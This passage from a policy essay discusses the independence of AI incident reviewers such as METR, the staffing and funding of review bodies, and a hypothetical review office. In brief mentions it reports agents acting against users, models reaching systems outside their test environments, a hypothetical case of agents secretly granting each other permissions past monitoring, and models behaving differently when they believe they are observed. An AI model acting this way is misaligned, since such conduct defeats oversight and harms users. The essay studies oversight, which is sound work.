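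METR reviewed the same subject again in November 2026, with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its public report, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was only just under two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two", a criticism it could make only because it had read both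 versions.

The accompanying assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would have welcomed this finding, which makes any bias in it hard to recognise. The finding suggests that Anthropic may be close to a safety threshold or already past it. But it also supports Amodei's public argument that AI is speeding up its own development, and investors might take it as good news.

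### How much a record of criticism proves

METR's criticisms of Anthropic are only weak evidence that METR is independent, because even an evaluator that wanted to please the company would need to include some criticism to be believed. As an invented example, if an independent evaluator includes a serious criticism in 95% of its reviews and a compliant one does so in 80%, a reader who initially thought both equally likely would see one such review and raise the probability of independence to only 54%.

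Rejecting a company's main conclusion would be better evidence of independence. If an independent evaluator did this in 10% of reviews and a compliant one in 2%, a single rejection would raise a 50% probability that the evaluator is independent to 83%. In October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. If each review were a separate test, three acceptances would lower the same 50% probability to 44%. The drop is small because even a strict evaluator usually accepts a correct conclusion, and Anthropic's may have been correct all three times.

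A compliant evaluator would tend to choose objections that do the company little harm, such as a request for clearer wording. METR's remark about "roughly two" was more awkward for Anthropic, because it concerned a difference between what the company wrote privately and what it told the public. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and left the remark in, so it may not have minded very much.

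The ties themselves can't show bias either, because METR's staff would have the same friends, office and funders whether or not these affected its reviews. People also tend to acquire such ties by working in the field, which is how they learn to evaluate models, so METR's connections partly reflect its qualifications. To detect bias, someone would have to compare METR's conclusions with those of an equally skilled evaluator who had no such ties and reviewed the same material. Nobody outside can yet do this for the November assessment because most of the important evidence is redacted.

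METR's work on monitoring systems is easier to judge. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October METR and Redwood Research reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. The testers found several new weaknesses in each exercise. A company's engineers can confirm a reported weakness by reproducing it, even if the tester has friends at the company, but this doesn't show whether the tester reported every weakness she found or examined a friend's code as closely as a stranger's.

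## Proposals for choosing, paying and staffing reviewers

An appointing body that excludes everyone with a tie to the lab may have very few people left to appoint. In a hypothetical example, 60 people know enough about advanced AI models to review a lab's safety failure. If 80% of them own no shares in the lab, 48 remain. If 70% of those 48 have not worked there recently, about 34 remain, and if 60% of those have no close tie to its staff, about 20 remain. If a third of those 20 can start within a week, the body has about seven people to choose from.

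Seven reviewers could be enough for one review, since only three people reviewed the Hugging Face incident. But a review needs specific skills, and if a quarter of qualified people understand how labs monitor their agents, there is a 13% chance (0.75⁷) that none of the seven does. Several labs may also need reviewers at once. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models reaching systems outside their test environments, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Few of these incidents would need a full review, but a body that assigned five of its seven people to one lab's review could not staff a second.

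The table shows what happens if the body loosens its rules, pays people to stay on call, or trains outsiders in advance.

| Change | Eligible | Able to start within a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7 |
| Allow shareholders | 25 | 8 |
| Allow recent employees | 29 | 10 |
| Allow people with close ties to staff | 34 | 11 |
| Allow all three | 60 | 20 |
| Pay people to stay on call, so that half can start | 20 | 10 |
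| Train 20 outsiders, of whom 18 have no ties | 38 | 13 |
| Train outsiders and pay people to stay on call | 38 | 19 |

The rows that drop a single rule are optimistic because they assume that one tie doesn't make another more likely. If all 12 shareholders got their shares by working at the lab recently, neither allowing shareholders nor making them sell would add anyone. Training outsiders adds more people than dropping any single rule, and keeps all the rules in place. But it has to happen before the incident, and the teachers would mostly come from the same 60 people.

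Embedding evaluators in labs could further shrink the pool of eligible reviewers. Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. If a lab's safeguards fail after an organisation has spent months assessing them, any of its staff who review the failure would be reviewing their own work. If a quarter of the 20 eligible people worked for such organisations, 15 would remain, of whom five could start within a week.

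METR suggests that a narrower initial investigation could establish basic facts quickly, according to The Decoder. A few reviewers could start on that in the first week while the others finish their current work.

### Four ways to staff a review

METR usually uses people who know the field and disclose their ties. The main argument for this is that outsiders would miss too much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Krywko also describes a recent finding by Transluce that models behave differently depending on who they think is talking to them, and tended to be more cautious with AI lab employees. The effects were small on average, but a reviewer who reran a model after an incident might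 see better behaviour than it had shown at the time, and wrongly blame the circumstances. An experienced tester would at least know to look for this, though Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, says the field doesn't know how to solve it.

Chiodo also makes a good case for keeping reviewers at a distance. Auditors who have a desk at the company and join staff for drinks on Fridays come to think of them as friends, which makes it harder to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both were talking about embedded evaluators. A reviewer who visits for a few weeks has less time to make friends, but Petra already has friends at the company.

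An appointing body could bar connected experts and recruit from security, auditing and accident investigation. People from these fields know how to reconstruct events and preserve evidence, and they are less likely to share AI researchers' assumptions about what counts as normal. But such a bar is hard to combine with Chiodo's demand for matching expertise, because most people who have done a given job at a leading lab learned it at one of a handful of companies. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that AI assessments need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone to judge everything. That seems right for incident reviews too, and it is a reason to appoint a mixed team rather than exclude all connected experts.

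Others want a public body with legal powers. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 400 other scientists called for an international AI regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be left to police itself and notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is calling for a slowdown while Anthropic leads the race.

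The best argument for a public body is that a company can't avoid a review by keeping quiet. Koch (2026) and two co-authors point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They add that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The authors help AI whistleblowers, so they probably hear more about companies that hide incidents than about those that report them promptly, but a board that depends on invitations still can't review an incident it has never heard of.

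A board with the power to compel evidence would also free reviewers from worrying about being invited back. It would take years to set up, though, and would have to hire from the same 60 people. A government may also avoid appointing a demanding board if it wants its companies to win an international race, or appoint an unfair one if it is feuding with a particular company.

Licensing private evaluators would be quicker, because the firms already exist. A regulator would set standards of competence and independence, and a firm that broke them could lose its licence. Desai wants assessors to declare commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from a rule requiring them. But most of these safeguards have long been normal in financial auditing.

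Licensing may be premature because no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find, as Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement about Accenture. A regulator would have to write those standards before it could license anyone.

Professional firms may also be close to the existing network. Desai praises a new service that combines accountants' examinations of security controls with technical certification from a company called AIUC. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter lists Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce, as a co-founder of AIUC. An appointing body that chose AIUC to avoid METR's connections would therefore fail, though the connection doesn't make the certification unreliable.

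Licensing also doesn't settle who chooses the reviewer. A lab that could pick any licensed firm could pick the most lenient one.

### What companies and governments have proposed

METR published its call for root-cause investigations on July 28, 2026. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least thoroughly reviewing the work. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Reviewers would need the company's agreement to do any of this. METR has an interest in the proposal because it plans to use some of its latest round of donations to fund incident investigations, according to its updates.

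The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document, came two months later. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed it on September 29. Mascellino lists its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
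- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the text allows that Congress or regulators might later turn its measures into rules. Desai objects that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep its promise with a thorough assessment and another with a superficial one. The external auditor also assesses whether controls work, which is different from finding out why one failed.

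*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines US legislation that would require companies to disclose serious incidents and share key sensitive information with independent evaluators, regulators or both. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the main points of the proposal.

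These rules would bind both Anthropic and its competitors, but Anthropic might find them easier to meet because it has already adopted some of them. Amodei concedes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". The important gap for incident reviews is that Stanton's summary includes a duty to disclose a serious incident, but no rule about who would investigate it or choose the investigators.

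The outline may not become law soon. Democrats, who have promised to make AI a priority, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate.

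California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already require companies to report some incidents, and the White House has taken steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, as Amodei notes. But a reporting requirement alone doesn't determine who chooses the reviewers, who pays them or what they may see.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter comes closer to filling this gap. Its signatories want evaluators from several organisations embedded at each company, with protection from retaliatory lawsuits, to assess significant incidents of real-world harm as well as models. People with access would then already be in place when an incident happened. But an evaluator who had approved the monitoring before it failed should serve as a witness in the review rather than lead it.

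### A worked design

One system could combine the best features of these proposals. Suppose agents maintaining the code at Petra's old lab have spent a week granting each other permissions they shouldn't have, and the monitoring missed it. The lab reports this to a review office that no AI company controls. The office pays a pool of 80 reviewers, the original 60 and the 20 trained outsiders, to stay on call.

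The main argument for a standing pool of reviewers is speed. NASA chose the original Columbia board within hours, and OpenAI agreed terms with its reviewers within weeks. If nobody else has reviewers ready, the organisation at fault will usually choose them. With the pool, 19 people without ties to the lab can start within a week. Ten of them are experienced people from the original 60, so the chance that none of those ten understands agent monitoring is about 6%. The main dangers are that members who train together could come to share the same blind spots, and that labs would know whom to offer jobs before anything went wrong. Replacing a fifth of the members each year would help, but would also waste some of the training.

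The office then draws the team at random from available people with the right skills. The evidence for this is the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more honestly when factories could neither choose nor pay them, although independent engineers were also checking their readings. A random draw may miss the person who knows most about this lab's systems. A harder problem is deciding who appoints the office's directors. If the six companies that signed the accord ran the office jointly, no single lab could control it, but all six would have an interest in mild findings. A statute could give the directors fixed terms and require them to publish their reasons for each appointment, which would limit but not eliminate pressure from companies and politicians.

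Before anyone starts work, candidates tell the office about their ties to the lab. Petra, for example, declares her shares, her old job and her friends on the monitoring team. Sah and Loewenstein's experiments suggest that some people will give up a conflict of interest if they know in advance that they must disclose it. Unlike ordinary readers of a disclosure, the office can also appoint someone else. The declarations take a day or two, and some good candidates will refuse to describe their private lives. Critics could fairly complain that the public has to trust the office's judgement. The office could partly address this by publishing the type of each tie and the parts of the review it affects, without naming private individuals such as Petra's flatmate.

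Petra and four other people who know the lab well join the fact-finding group. She can tell the others which engineer would know why an alert had stopped firing. This is valuable because, as Chiodo told Krywko, auditors primarily need access to people, and a million documents are no more useful to them than none. One of the unconnected analysts leads the group and decides what it requests. This arrangement is modeled on the NTSB's party system, which separates fact-finding from analysis. That system has proved practical, but nobody has measured how much bias it prevents.

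The separation is also harder to maintain in software than in an aircraft hangar, because anyone can see a cracked bolt, but choosing which of several thousand transcripts matter is already a judgement. The leader therefore adds a random sample to the ones Petra's group recommends. Lab staff also need protection to speak freely. Koch reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI disputes that the dismissals were about speaking out, but the lab's engineers may not want to risk dismissal by talking to reviewers. The office would need a legal power to interview them without a manager present.

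Five analysts write the conclusions, and at least three of them have no tie to the lab. The other two may have weak ties, such as having worked on monitoring at a competitor. The Spanish promotion exams support excluding people as close to the lab as Petra, since strong ties there did more harm than good, while Li's study of NIH grants suggests that knowing the field is worth a little bias. The drawback is that unconnected analysts need time to learn how the lab works and, like new audit partners, may do worse at first. They may also defer to the two members who know most, which would make their majority nominal. To make this less likely, each analyst writes down a conclusion on every main question before the group discusses it. The FDA has its advisers vote simultaneously for a similar reason.

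A pooled fund pays for all this. If ten people work for eight weeks at $10,000 a week each and use $400,000 of computing, as the Hugging Face reviewers did, one review costs $1.2 million. Paying 80 people $30,000 a year to stay on call adds $2.4 million a year. With four reviews a year, the annual total is $7.2 million, or $1.2 million for each of the accord's six companies. The pay figures are invented, but even if they are several times too low, the total would be small compared with what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on evaluation, so money would not be the main constraint.

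The evidence for pooling is reasonable but indirect. Bond ratings rose when S&P began charging the companies it rated, though better information may explain part of the rise. Central payment was only one part of the Gujarat reforms. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. METR already receives money from pooled philanthropic funds and from the UK government's AI Security Institute, so evaluators can work this way. But a company that dislikes a report can stop contributing to a voluntary pool. A compulsory levy would prevent that but would need legislation, and reviewers who depend on a levy may hesitate to recommend anything that would shrink the whole industry.

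When analysts disagree, the office could publish each view with the names of those who hold it. For example, the office might publish an agreed account of what happened after three weeks of work, and the five analysts might finish their conclusions after eight. Three might think the lab should have noticed the agents within a day, and two that a week was reasonable, given how the agents hid their activity. Readers would learn less from a compromise such as "the lab could have responded faster." The main precedent is Feynman's appendix to the Challenger report, though a single famous dissent is weak evidence. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum also asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ. Writing up the disagreement might take another week. The lab would almost certainly quote the two lenient analysts in its press release, and some reviewers may dissent to look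 independent.

The lab asks the office to remove 12 passages, and the office accepts nine. The office then publishes a list giving each removed passage's location, its length, the reason for removing it and whether any conclusion depends on it. No experiment has tested such lists. The argument for them comes from Li and Liu's model, in which readers can't distinguish an expert who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. In practice, beSpacific (2026), a website that reposted the summary of the Hugging Face review, included its full redaction statement, so at least some people who never opened the report knew that OpenAI had removed material.

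Arguing over the 12 passages delays the report by ten days, the minimum notice the NTSB normally gives a company before publishing its trade secrets. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but kept the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Chiodo told Krywko that a company reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and would still object to this process. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, not technical. Giving the final decision to the office answers part of their objection, but the office may need the lab's engineers to tell it whether a passage would help an attacker.
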